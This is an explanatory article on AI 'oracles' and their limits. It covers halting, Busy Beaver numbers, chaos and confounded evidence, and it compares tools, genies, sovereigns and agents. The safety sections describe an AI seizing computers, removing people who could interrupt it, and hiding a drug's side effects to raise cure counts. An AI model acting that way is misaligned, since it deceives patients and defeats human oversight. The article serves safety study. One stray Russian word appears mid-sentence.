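# AI as an oracle: what a question-answering machine can answer, and the risks when it also acts

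## What an oracle is, and how it differs from a tool and an agent

An oracle is an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined it in *Thinking inside the box*. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and is used for highly capable systems. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried that a machine more intelligent than any person would have great power to direct the future toward goals that might be flawed. They examined the oracle as one way to limit that power and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

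The idea of an oracle matters to anyone who wants true answers from a machine with more knowledge than they have. They have to work out whether the question has an answer a machine could find, and whether the machine's reply is its best estimate or just something agreeable. They also have to check an answer they could not have produced themselves. All of this is harder when the machine also buys things, sends messages and runs code.

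The definition needs the word "except" because an answer itself affects the world when somebody reads it, and that person may act on it. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference page on a forum about reasoning and AI, explains that a system with channels for taking in questions and giving out answers is not causally isolated. An oracle therefore still has one narrow way of affecting the world.

### One request, several kinds of system

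Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes four "castes" of advanced AI: the oracle, the tool, the genie and the sovereign. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014) summarises the chapter for a reading group. The differences are clearest if a person asks all four to find a cure for the same disease.

An oracle replies in words. Asked how to treat a disease, it names a compound and a dose, perhaps with the probability that the treatment works, and people do everything that follows, from making the compound to testing it. An oracle can be very narrow; Bostrom counts the pocket calculator as one, since it is better than any human at arithmetic and only reports results. The LessWrong page also divides question-answering systems by the kind of answer they give. A predictor gives probabilities for future data, a question-answerer answers the particular question, and an advisor addresses the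 less well-defined question of what people should do. For example, an advisor might reply that the money for treating one disease would save more lives if it were spent on another.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the tool in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), reproduces the argument. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and which leaves the driver free to change the settings or ignore the result. A tool, as he described it, has two instructions:

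1. Calculate which action would maximise some parameter, using the data already in hand.
2. Summarise the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of that action and the other actions that scored well.

An agent has the same first instruction as a tool, but its second is to execute the action. Asked for a cure, a tool would rank compounds by a measure such as predicted five-year survival, and show the runners-up and the expected side effects alongside the top compound. The user could then decide that side effects matter more and run the tool again.

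Karnofsky's idea of a tool overlaps with that of an oracle. He kept them apart because the oracles he had read about were either hostile agents locked in a box or agents carefully built to want to be helpful, whereas his tool had no wants at all. Bostrom uses the term "oracle" more loosely. His oracle may be a tool on the inside, or it may be a full rational agent that can affect the world only through its answers. One machine can be both an oracle and a tool, because "oracle" describes what a system can do to the world, while "tool" describes its lack of wants.

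A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. It would order the chemicals, run the laboratory, deliver the drug and stop. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the genie as a system for orders of limited scope, which it can complete with a limited amount of effort. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's.) The entry's example is an order to "cure cancer" without killing the patients or causing other side effects, a condition that a person would leave unspoken. A genie can ask its user questions before and during the work. Bostrom adds that it could describe what it is about to do before doing it.

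A sovereign is an AI that acts without waiting for requests, pursuing open-ended goals, possibly over a very long time. If its goal were to reduce human illness, it would decide for itself which disease to work on first, and would continue after curing it. Grace points out that an AI with an ordinary office job would also be a sovereign, as would an artificial human being, although the name suggests a ruler.

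An agent is any system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, so the term covers both the genie and the sovereign. Bostrom himself says the difference between those two is small. An order as broad as "end disease" would make a genie almost a sovereign. He also holds that each caste can more or less imitate the others. For example, a person can ask an oracle for a complete plan and follow it, or order a genie to only answer questions. The castes differ mainly in how people would keep control of them, and researchers still disagree about which kind is wiser to build.

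### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

Real systems often fall between these categories, so scales are useful too. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) comes from LawZero, a research organisation that is trying to build a predictor with no goals of its own. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, with three components that each serve as a scale.

A system's affordances are the actions it can take. A weighing scale can only display a weight. A chess-playing robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and execute code.

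Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred outcomes. The paper makes this more exact with an idea about symmetry: a goal-directed system favours one outcome over another, all else being equal, where it might as easily have favoured the reverse. One of its examples is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. Suppose the program looks at scans and gives a probability *p* that each shows a tumour. Under the usual training score, the program earns the logarithm of whatever probability it gave to the correct label. If 30% of scans of a certain kind do show tumours, the program scores best on average by reporting 30%, and it has no stake in which label turns out to be right. Now let the developers count tumour cases double. If the true frequency is *q*, the average score becomes

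2*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is highest at *p* = 2*q*/(1 + *q*). For the same scans the best report is now about 46%. The evidence has not changed. The developers have put a preference into the program, and it shows up as a tilt in the answers.

In this scheme, intelligence means efficiently acquiring and using abilities such as learning, memory and inference, whatever their purpose.

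Fornasiere and colleagues call a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and they argue that removing any one substantially reduces the risk. A brilliant and determined system with no affordances cannot affect anything, and a brilliant system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in one direction more than another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the same three components, made the stronger claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers it describes. The 2026 wording is easier to defend, at least for oracles, because an oracle with no affordances could not deliver an answer.

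The scales place four familiar machines roughly as follows.

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Shows digits | None | Next to none: it does not learn or infer |
| Chess engine | Shows a move, or plays it | Strong, but only about the result of the game | Very high at chess, absent elsewhere |
| Chatbot | Writes text to a person | Some, which it acquires in training | Broad |
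| Coding agent | Edits files, runs programs, often reaches the internet | More, because it works toward finishing a task | Broad, and often from the same model as a chatbot |

A chess engine can be both a tool and goal-directed. In the LawZero paper, Fornasiere and colleagues use it as an example of goal-directedness because it prefers winning to losing, while Karnofsky listed Rybka, a chess engine, among programs that work as tools. Karnofsky asked whether the program executes its best-scoring move or only displays it. Fornasiere and colleagues ask whether the score favours one outcome over another. An engine that displays "knight to f3" for a human player is a tool by Karnofsky's test, but it still has a goal by theirs.

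### How developers make a language model, and what a scaffold adds

The chatbot and the coding agent both run on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Developers train it by adjusting the strengths of the connections between these units, instead of writing its rules by hand. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) describes training in two stages. Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist who co-wrote the LawZero paper.

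In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to imitate an enormous quantity of human writing by repeatedly predicting how passages continue. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the network's connections to make the real continuation a little more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but is not yet much good at answering questions. Given the words "find me a cure for this disease", it may continue with a doctor's reply or with another patient making the same plea, since both follow such words in human writing.

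In the LawZero paper's terms, a base model is not goal-directed as a predictor of its training text. But both that paper and Bengio's essay mention that people wrote the text, and people pursue goals. A model that continues their sentences can also reproduce their pursuit of goals.

Developers then usually train the base model on chosen examples of good responses. The second stage is trial and error, which researchers call reinforcement learning. The model makes an attempt, something scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bengio distinguishes three settings.

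- On problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, the model gets a reward when the answer is right. It learns to write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before it answers.
- On tasks, it gets a reward for completing a piece of work by using software or dealing with people.
- On human approval, it gets a reward when raters like its response, or when another AI system predicts that they would.

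The reward depends directly on being right only for checkable problems, and most questions people ask about medicine or politics can't be checked that way. A reward based on approval can go to an answer because it is true or because it is pleasant.

Rewards stop when training ends, but the network goes on behaving as if they were still coming. When Bengio writes that such a system "seeks" or "tries" to do something, he uses these words to describe and predict this behaviour, and makes no claim about consciousness.

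A finished model still only produces text. To get a product, developers combine it with other parts: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. The part that turns a model into an agent is the scaffold, ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and acts on what it writes. In outline, the scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available programs, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a line that names one of them and what to do with it. The scaffold runs that program, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, and the loop continues until the model writes that the task is complete. (Engineers call the available programs "tools", which has nothing to do with Karnofsky's sense of the word.)

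With a scaffold, the same model that would have answered the request for a cure with a paragraph can search the literature, run a statistical analysis and email a laboratory. A system's affordances can therefore change quickly without any change in its intelligence. Its goal-directedness can change too, because, as Fornasiere and colleagues note, a scaffold can supply a goal even to a model that had none as a predictor.

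### Products that answer and act

For a short time, the best-known AI product looked like an oracle. Quillette (2024), an online magazine, applied Bostrom's word "oracle" to ChatGPT as it was at its launch in November 2022, and "genie" to the Custom GPTs of November 2023, which users could link to actions. "Oracle" was a fair description of what ChatGPT could do, but it didn't justify concluding that the system was a tool without goals, since OpenAI had already trained it on human approval.

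AI systems moved quickly toward action after that. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes agents with real accounts and credentials that browse the web, make purchases, write and deploy code, send email and move money. The leading public systems of December 2026 both answer and act, and even a factual question may set off a series of searches and calculations before the system answers. Someone who wants a pure oracle now has to withhold the scaffold deliberately, and perhaps also train the model differently.

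### Four questions to put to an oracle

How much an oracle could help depends heavily on the question. Someone might ask it whether a program ever stops, whether a drug will lower mortality, whether a bank will fail within a year, or whether it is wrong to eat animals.

Whether a program stops depends only on the program and its input, but watching it run for a year does not show that it will run forever. Whether a drug lowers mortality is a fact about human bodies, but if too few patients have taken it, there may not be enough evidence for any intelligence to work out the answer. A trusted machine's forecast that a bank will fail can help cause the failure, because depositors who hear it may withdraw their money. Two people who agree on every fact about farms and animal minds can still disagree about whether eating animals is wrong, or whether that question has a true answer.

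## Deciding whether a question can be answered at all

An oracle can fail to answer a question for reasons that more intelligence would not remove. There may be no method that works for every question of that kind. A method may exist but need more steps than any computer could carry out. Or the evidence may fit several answers equally well. It helps to know which of these is the trouble, because a faster computer may bring down the cost of an answer but can't replace a measurement that nobody took. (Questions with no agreed fact of the matter, such as whether it is wrong to eat animals, raise a different difficulty.)

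### A program that does the opposite

Suppose a company sells an oracle that is guaranteed to determine correctly, in finite time, whether any given program halts or runs forever on any given input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) goes through the usual argument that no company could honour this guarantee.

1. A programmer writes a program, here called Contrary, that takes the text of some program *p* as its input.
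2. Contrary contains a copy of the oracle, and uses it to find out whether *p* would halt if *p* received its own text as input.
3. If the oracle's answer is "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary halts at once.
4. The programmer now runs Contrary on its own text. The oracle has to say whether Contrary halts on Contrary. If it replies "halts", Contrary loops forever. If it replies "runs forever", Contrary halts.

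Either reply is wrong. The oracle can avoid a wrong reply only by never replying, which also breaks the guarantee.

The halting problem is the class of questions that ask whether a given program will eventually stop. Mathematicians call this class undecidable because no algorithm answers every question in it correctly. The argument applies to an AI oracle because it requires only that the oracle be a program, which a programmer can build into another program. A language model running on an ordinary computer meets this requirement, and so would a far more intelligent successor.

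Textbooks usually credit the result to a 1936 paper by Alan Turing. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this argument in it. Turing did prove an equivalent result there, that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

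Turing also used the word "oracle", but for something no AI could be. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1938) imagined an unspecified means of solving every problem of deciding whether, for each number *x*, some number *y* makes a given simple calculation come out as zero. Halting questions fit this form, since a program halts if it stops after some number of steps. He said nothing about the oracle's nature except that it "cannot be a machine".

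He then attached the oracle to an ordinary machine and called the combination an o-machine. Whenever an o-machine reaches a particular internal state, it passes a formula to the oracle and continues in one of two ways, depending on the answer. An o-machine can therefore settle the halting question for every ordinary program, but no o-machine can settle it for all o-machines. If one could, a programmer could use it to build a new Contrary and get the same contradiction. (Turing's own version was about whether a machine prints infinitely many digits.) A stronger oracle could settle the question for all these o-machines, but not for machines equipped with that stronger oracle, and so on without end.

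### Statements that no proof settles

Asking for a proof in each case does not get round the missing algorithm. A proof starts from axioms, statements that mathematicians accept without proof, and the standard list is a version of set theory called ZF. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if a list of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic and simple enough for a program to print out, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from it. *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026) describes this result as a proof that mathematics can never have a "theory of everything".

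*Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) describes a short proof of this result that uses the halting problem. Suppose some axioms prove only true statements about halting and settle every halting question. To find out whether a program *p* halts, another program could print all the theorems that follow from the axioms until it reached either "*p* halts" or "*p* runs forever". One of the two would have to come up eventually, so this program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The axioms must therefore leave some halting questions open, and in fact infinitely many, because a programmer could deal with a finite number of exceptions by writing their answers into the program. All the open cases are programs that run forever, because if a program halts, the record of its run proves that it does.

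Each Busy Beaver number is a definite whole number, but no algorithm can calculate all of them. The numbers concern Turing machines, very simple computers that have a fixed number of internal states and read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any *n*-state machine takes on a blank tape before halting, leaving out the machines that never halt. Anyone who knew BB(*n*) could find out whether any *n*-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for that many steps. If it were still going after that, it would never stop. An algorithm that calculated BB(*n*) for every *n* would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

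The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved that the fifth is 47,176,870, the first new value in over 40 years. Their proof lists 181,385,789 five-state machines and shows whether each one halts. They wrote it in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

Nobody knows the sixth value. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page kept by the people working on the problem, a contributor called mxdys found a six-state machine in June 2025 that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. The notation 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. A tower with *that* many tens gives a second number, and a tower with that second number of tens gives the bound. As of October 30, 2026, mxdys had still not been able to classify 608 six-state machines, counting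 equivalent ones once.

One of the obstacles is a machine called Antihydra. In effect, it starts from the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, and it halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd results as even ones. If odd and even results are about equally common, it will almost certainly never halt. The wiki calls such a machine "probviously" non-halting, but nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts.

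At some point ZF stops being enough. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes a 215-state machine that searches all proofs from the ZF axioms and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this. Such a proof would establish ZF's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this strength. Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that a consistent ZF therefore can't determine the Busy Beaver value for that number of states or any larger one. If ZF could prove the value, it could also prove that the machine never halts, because the machine would still be running after that many steps.

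The threshold is at least 6 states and at most 215. The first explicit machine of this kind, which Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built in 2016, had 7,910 states, and by August 2025 the record was 432. Four more improvements came within ten days in October 2026, three of them with help from AI systems. Aaronson has conjectured that the threshold is at most 20.

### Undecidable or only unsolved

The undecidability of the halting problem doesn't imply that an oracle will never solve some famous open problem, because the theorem concerns an infinite class of questions, and only an infinite class can be undecidable. Poonen points out that a single yes-or-no question can't be undecidable in this sense. One short program prints "yes" and another prints "no", and one of the two is correct, even if nobody knows which. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) extends the point to any finite list.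 A list of *n* yes-or-no questions has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible sets of answers, and a program that prints the right set exists.

Turing's 1938 paper showed that his imaginary oracle could решить the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from the 1850s that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Much later, Aaronson described an explicit 5,372-state machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false. For years nobody knew whether that machine would halt. Mathematicians using AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, so it never does. Halting is undecidable in general, but they needed an argument for just one machine. In December 2026, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, reported two proofs that settle another single problem, the long-standing VP versus VNP conjecture.

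A single statement can still be independent of particular axioms, as with the 215-state machine, but this has to be proved for each case. Nobody has proved it for Antihydra. Whether Antihydra halts may be independent of ZF, or settling the question may only take a good idea, so an oracle that had failed to find a proof would be wrong to report that none exists.

### Answers that cost too much

Some questions can be answered by a method that is certain to work but takes far too long. An extreme example is the record six-state machine, which halts, so a person could in principle run it and count its steps. But the step count is too long for any oracle to print in full. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that even the much smaller record from 2022 was too long to write out with one digit on every atom in the cosmos.

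Yet mxdys showed, without running the machine step by step, that it halts. Special simulators prove general rules about how patterns on the tape develop, and applying one rule once can cover an enormous number of steps. For an earlier record holder, this meant finding the remainder when numbers far too long to write down are divided by 3. So an oracle may be able to say whether a machine halts, or give a number's remainder, even when the full number is impossible to write out.

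A van that has to visit 60 towns and return home has about 7 × 10<sup>79</sup> possible round trips, close to the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Trying them all is hopeless, but existing software can find the shortest trip for that many towns because it rules out huge groups of routes at once. So "too much computation" usually means "too much by any method we know". Of all the limits in this section, the amount of computation needed is the one that a more intelligent oracle is most likely to push back, since it could discover a faster method that people had missed.

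### Evidence that fits more than one answer

Intelligence and computing power help much less when the available facts don't determine the answer. Suppose an oracle has the records of 2,000 patients with the same disease, half of whom took a certain drug. Within a year, 10% of those who took it died, compared with 20% of the others. Someone asks whether the drug lowers mortality.

Suppose records show that 10% of patients who took a drug died, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Two models fit these records perfectly. In the first, the drug halves every patient's risk of dying from 20% to 10%. In the second, the drug does nothing, but doctors mostly gave it to robust patients, who have a 5% risk of dying, rather than frail ones, who have a 25% risk. If a quarter of the patients who took the drug and three quarters of those who didn't were frail, the death rates would be 10% and 20%.

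If all 2,000 patients took the drug, the first model predicts 200 deaths and the second predicts 300. Records of another million patients treated in the same way would not show which model is right unless they included frailty, because both models would fit those records too. A trial that assigned the drug by coin toss could distinguish the models, since it would put about equal shares of frail patients in both groups. The first model predicts that 10% of patients in the trial would die with the drug and 20% without it, while the second predicts 15% in each group.

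Forecasts can fail for lack of evidence even when everyone agrees on the causes. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the error doubles every two days, an initial error *e* becomes

*e* × 2<sup>*t*/2</sup>

after *t* days. Over a week it grows by a factor of 2<sup>3.5</sup>, or about 11. To forecast one week further ahead with the same accuracy, meteorologists would need starting measurements about 11 times finer. For two more weeks they would need them 128 times finer.

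The measurement precision needed to forecast further ahead depends on how quickly errors double, and estimates of this doubling time differ. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) gives two to three days for atmospheric models. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports measured times of 33 to 37 hours in several AI weather models. It takes two days as the theoretical maximum for large weather systems, a figure that goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. With a doubling time of 35 hours, each additional week of forecasting requires measurements about 28 times more precise.

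*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that useful forecasts could reach further ahead. The study found that GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, could keep some skill for about 30 days if given ideal starting conditions, but nobody has a way to identify those conditions at the time of the forecast. GraphCast's errors also doubled about once a day, and the model lacks the very fast early growth of small-scale errors that appears in detailed physical models, so the real atmosphere may be harder to predict.

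Chaos is a different problem from undecidability. Forecasts of chaotic systems go wrong because the starting data are slightly inaccurate, and perfect data would fix them. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) lists questions about physical systems, including some in classical mechanics, that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, even with an exact description of the system.

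### An oracle inside the world it describes

The physicist David Wolpert found a limit that would apply even without chaos and with unlimited computing power. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) gives a single mathematical description of devices that observe, predict or remember. In simplified form, each device has a setting, which fixes the question, and an output, which is yes or no. The device can infer a fact about the world if, for each value the fact might have, some setting makes the device answer correctly whether the fact has that value.

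Now suppose the fact is the opposite of the device's own output, and someone sets the device to answer whether this fact is "yes". If the output is "yes", the fact is "no", and vice versa, so the output is always wrong. Every device therefore has at least one fact that it can't infer. The reasoning is close to that of Contrary, but it doesn't assume that the device is a computer, only that the device is part of the universe it draws conclusions about.

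The fact used in the proof is an artificial one about the device's own output, and the theorem puts no limit on what an oracle could learn about drugs or weather. It also doesn't prevent another machine from predicting an oracle. A later version of the theory, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), defines a stronger relation in which one device can, roughly, set up another for any question and report the other's conclusion. No two devices can do this to each other, but for almost any device, the theory allows a second that can do it to the first. One oracle could therefore fully predict another, provided that the other couldn't do the same in return. Forecasts that people hear and react to are a more practical case of an answer becoming part of the situation it describes.

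### What to reply, and how a false answer would show

An oracle that must always answer yes or no will sometimes have to guess, so it needs the option of answering "I don't know" and a reason to use it. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,328 programs from a software-verification contest. A model could answer that a program halts on every input, that it runs forever on some input, or "unknown". A correct "halts" earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 32. A correct "runs forever" earned 1 point if the model also gave a valid description of the endless run, known as a witness, and zero otherwise. A wrong "runs forever" lost 16 points, and "unknown" scored zero.

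Under these rules, a model that is right with probability *p* gains by replying "halts" only if

2*p* − 32(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* must be above about 94%. The same threshold applies to "runs forever" if the witness is sure to be valid.

Sultan and colleagues also had each model answer ten times, and counted the result as "unknown" unless all its definite answers agreed. This raised the score of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B from 225 to 2,895 without changing the model. GPT-5 scored 3,520 by this method and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have placed them behind only the contest's winning tool. So a very good record is possible on the sort of programs people write, even though the halting theorem rules out a perfect record on all programs.

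The witnesses were much less reliable than the verdicts. When GPT-5 correctly said that a program could run forever, its witness passed the check only about 41% of the time. A user who saw only the verdicts would have credited the model with more understanding of the programs than it could demonstrate.

"Undecidable" would be a bad reply when the question is whether one particular program halts, since the word applies to classes of programs. A good oracle would give a number of steps after which the program halts, a proof that it never does, or a report that it has found neither. Running the program can expose a false "runs forever" if the program stops, but without a number of steps it can never expose a false "halts", because the program might always stop later. If the oracle's maker claims that it can handle every program, a buyer can test the claim by building Contrary, which stops at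 once if the oracle answers "runs forever" and enters a loop, visible in its code, if the oracle answers "halts".

For the 215-state machine, the best reply is that if ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever but ZF can't prove that it does. If an oracle offers a proof from the ZF axioms anyway, either the proof contains a mistake or ZF contains a contradiction, and a mistake is far more likely.

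When the exact answer would take too much computation, the oracle can give a range and estimate how much the exact answer would need. For example, it could give the present record as a lower bound for BB(6). If it gave an exact value that was too low, a single six-state machine that ran longer before halting would refute it. For many other problems that need a lot of computation, the user can test the oracle on smaller versions with known answers, although success on those doesn't guarantee success on the large one.

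For the drug question, the oracle should describe both models, give a probability for each with its reasons, and name the trial that would decide between them. A user can test whether the oracle is overconfident by simulating 20 sets of patient records, tossing a coin to choose which model produces each set. Because the two models lead to the same statistics, nobody can expect to identify the right one more than about half the time. If the oracle names the cause with 95% confidence in every case, that confidence implies about 19 correct answers out of 20, but it will probably get about 10.

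An oracle asked whether it will rain on a day three months away should give roughly the usual chance of rain for that time of year, adjusted for conditions that change slowly enough to still matter by then, such as ocean temperatures. It could sound more impressive by naming the hour the rain will start. One such forecast might come true by luck, but over a few hundred the oracle would do no better than someone reading from a table of past averages.

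## Choosing between a system that answers and a system that acts

An oracle seems like the cautious choice because people can examine its answers before anyone acts on them. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about how much safety this provides, and about whether anyone would settle for a machine that only answers once they could have one that acts.

### Whether an answering machine needs goals

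Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had heard many people propose the oracle as an easy way to make advanced AI safe, on the grounds that a machine that only answered questions would need no goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), he replied that it would need goals to decide how to think. Very few of the sentences a machine could print are correct answers to a hard question, so to find one it has to choose what to learn, which methods to try and how to improve them. He suggested that people miss this because answering an easy question doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. Someone who tells a stranger that it is 7:30 isn't aware of wanting anything, though they bought a watch and turned their head to read it.

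A machine with a strong enough goal of answering well could take harmful steps to do so, such as seizing more computers to check an answer. People therefore tended to add a rule that the machine must affect the world only through its answers. Yudkowsky considered a literal version of this rule, in which the machine's utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, gives minus infinity whenever the machine affects anything by another route. But a running computer moves electrons, and its spinning hard drive pulls very slightly on everything nearby, so every option scores minus infinity and a machine that picks the highest score has no basis for choosing. The designers could exempt small effects, but chaos can turn those into large ones. They would also have to define "answering" so that a far more intelligent machine would understand it as they did.

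Yudkowsky thought that people could build an oracle, but that it would take much of the same work as building a safe agent. His hard drive example applies to a machine that maximises a score over states of the world, but the developers of language models never had to write a formula that covered hard drives.

In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom started from a machine like Yudkowsky's. Karnofsky complained in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* that they took for granted an "agent trapped in a box", with a drive of its own. If the machine is such an agent, the case for an oracle is that people have only one channel to guard and can also try to shape its goals. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found problems with the various control methods they examined, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

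### Display or execute

Karnofsky wanted a system without the drive. His tool, like Google Maps, would display the best-scoring action instead of carrying it out as an agent would, and it would have no reason to trick anyone into following its advice. Karnofsky also guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. If so, programmers could build any intelligent system as a tool by leaving out the instructions to carry out the chosen action.

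Some people objected that a tool would have to gather data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that it could work from a fixed set of data, perhaps with a few safe actions such as querying Google, and recommend any other data people should collect. Others expected rival teams to build agents anyway, in a race for power. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so the remedy was security against such people. A tool might also help researchers work out how to make an agent safe.

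Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that the word "display" hides a lot of difficulty. Google Maps uses shortcuts to find a good route quickly without checking every possible one. A tool for questions of every kind would need much more powerful shortcuts, and would sometimes have to invent them. People needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A tool that improved on such work would have to be capable of original research.

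Explaining the result is also hard. The full explanation of why a chess computer recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. The tool must give a shorter one, so its designers must decide what makes one explanation better than another. A reader of the debate imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is near and certain, and the patient commits suicide. By a careless measure of success, the answer was perfect because the disease is gone at no cost.

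Yudkowsky's points are good reasons to expect a general tool to be hard to build well. They don't show that letting the same machine execute its plans would be safer.

Bostrom compared his four castes in 2014 and found no simple order of safety. According to *Superintelligence 15*, he thought a genie seemed more dangerous than an oracle. Anyone who meant to confine a genie tightly might as well deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints. Grace doubts that a genie's preview of its plan would catch the worst mistakes, because a machine that misunderstands what people value won't know which details would horrify them. A sovereign is the hardest to correct, but an oracle or genie depends more on whoever gives it instructions, which is dangerous if that person has bad intentions.

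Bostrom suspected that the safety of tool AIs was an illusion, in a passage quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In his scenario, a programmer specifies what would count as success and leaves the software to search for a way to achieve it. A powerful search might produce a plan that begins by acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it. If the software also manages its own search, it might start carrying out that plan, and would then be an agent that nobody had designed. Bostrom thought it would be better in that case to build an agent openly, so that programmers could see what it was aiming for. The scenario requires either software that can do more than print text or a user who follows a plan without understanding it.

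*Tools versus agents*, another reply in the debate, rated a tool only slightly safer than a free agent and preferred the oracle. Karnofsky had ranked the tool above the oracle. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about how the machine would work inside, which nobody could check in 2012 because no general AI existed.

### Many services instead of one machine

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the need for a single all-purpose machine of any kind. He proposed a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. His main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text and outputs a translation, which completes its task. It could draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology without having any plans for the world. The collection as a whole becomes general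 because some services develop new ones when people want them.

In this scheme, the work of curing cancer is divided among AI systems and people rather than assigned to one machine. Some systems model cells, others design experiments or criticise proposals, and people use AI advice to decide on funding and clinical trials. The scheme also includes agents, as products for particular jobs.

Drexler also had an answer to the worry that an adviser would manipulate its client. It depends on whether the designers make the system choose the best plan or the most effective message. Suppose a harsh drug cures 90% of the patients who take it, but only 20% agree to take it after an honest description. A milder drug cures 60%, and 80% agree to take it. A system that ranks drugs by what happens *if the patient takes them* puts the harsh drug first and has nothing to gain from hiding its side effects.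 A system that chooses its words to produce as many cures as possible compares different numbers:

- An honest recommendation of the harsh drug cures 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of patients.
- An honest recommendation of the mild drug cures 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%.
- A recommendation of the harsh drug that conceals the side effects, so that 80% agree, cures 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

Lying gets the highest score when the patient's reaction counts, even though the system's aim is to cure people. Designers can avoid this by scoring the plans and leaving out the patient's reaction. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems whose messages appeal to customers.

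He also acknowledged that services working together could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Together, the services could build almost anything, including a dangerous general agent, and he expected somebody to use them to build one unless others actively prevented it.

### The argument that agents will win

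A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay commented that an AI confined to giving advice is slow, because people have to stay involved, and that its owner would lose to someone with an army of robots. Gwern's essay makes a much fuller case. Most of its examples date from before 2020, so it also serves as a forecast.

Part of the case for agents is what Gwern calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, as a tool does, and can also act when acting helps. Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have had enough experience to learn when to refrain from acting. But the proof leaves out the tool's user, who can act on what it displays. Together, the person and a good tool can do most of what the agent can, though more slowly. The proof also addresses only performance. The safety concern is that an agent that could have just answered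 will do something else.

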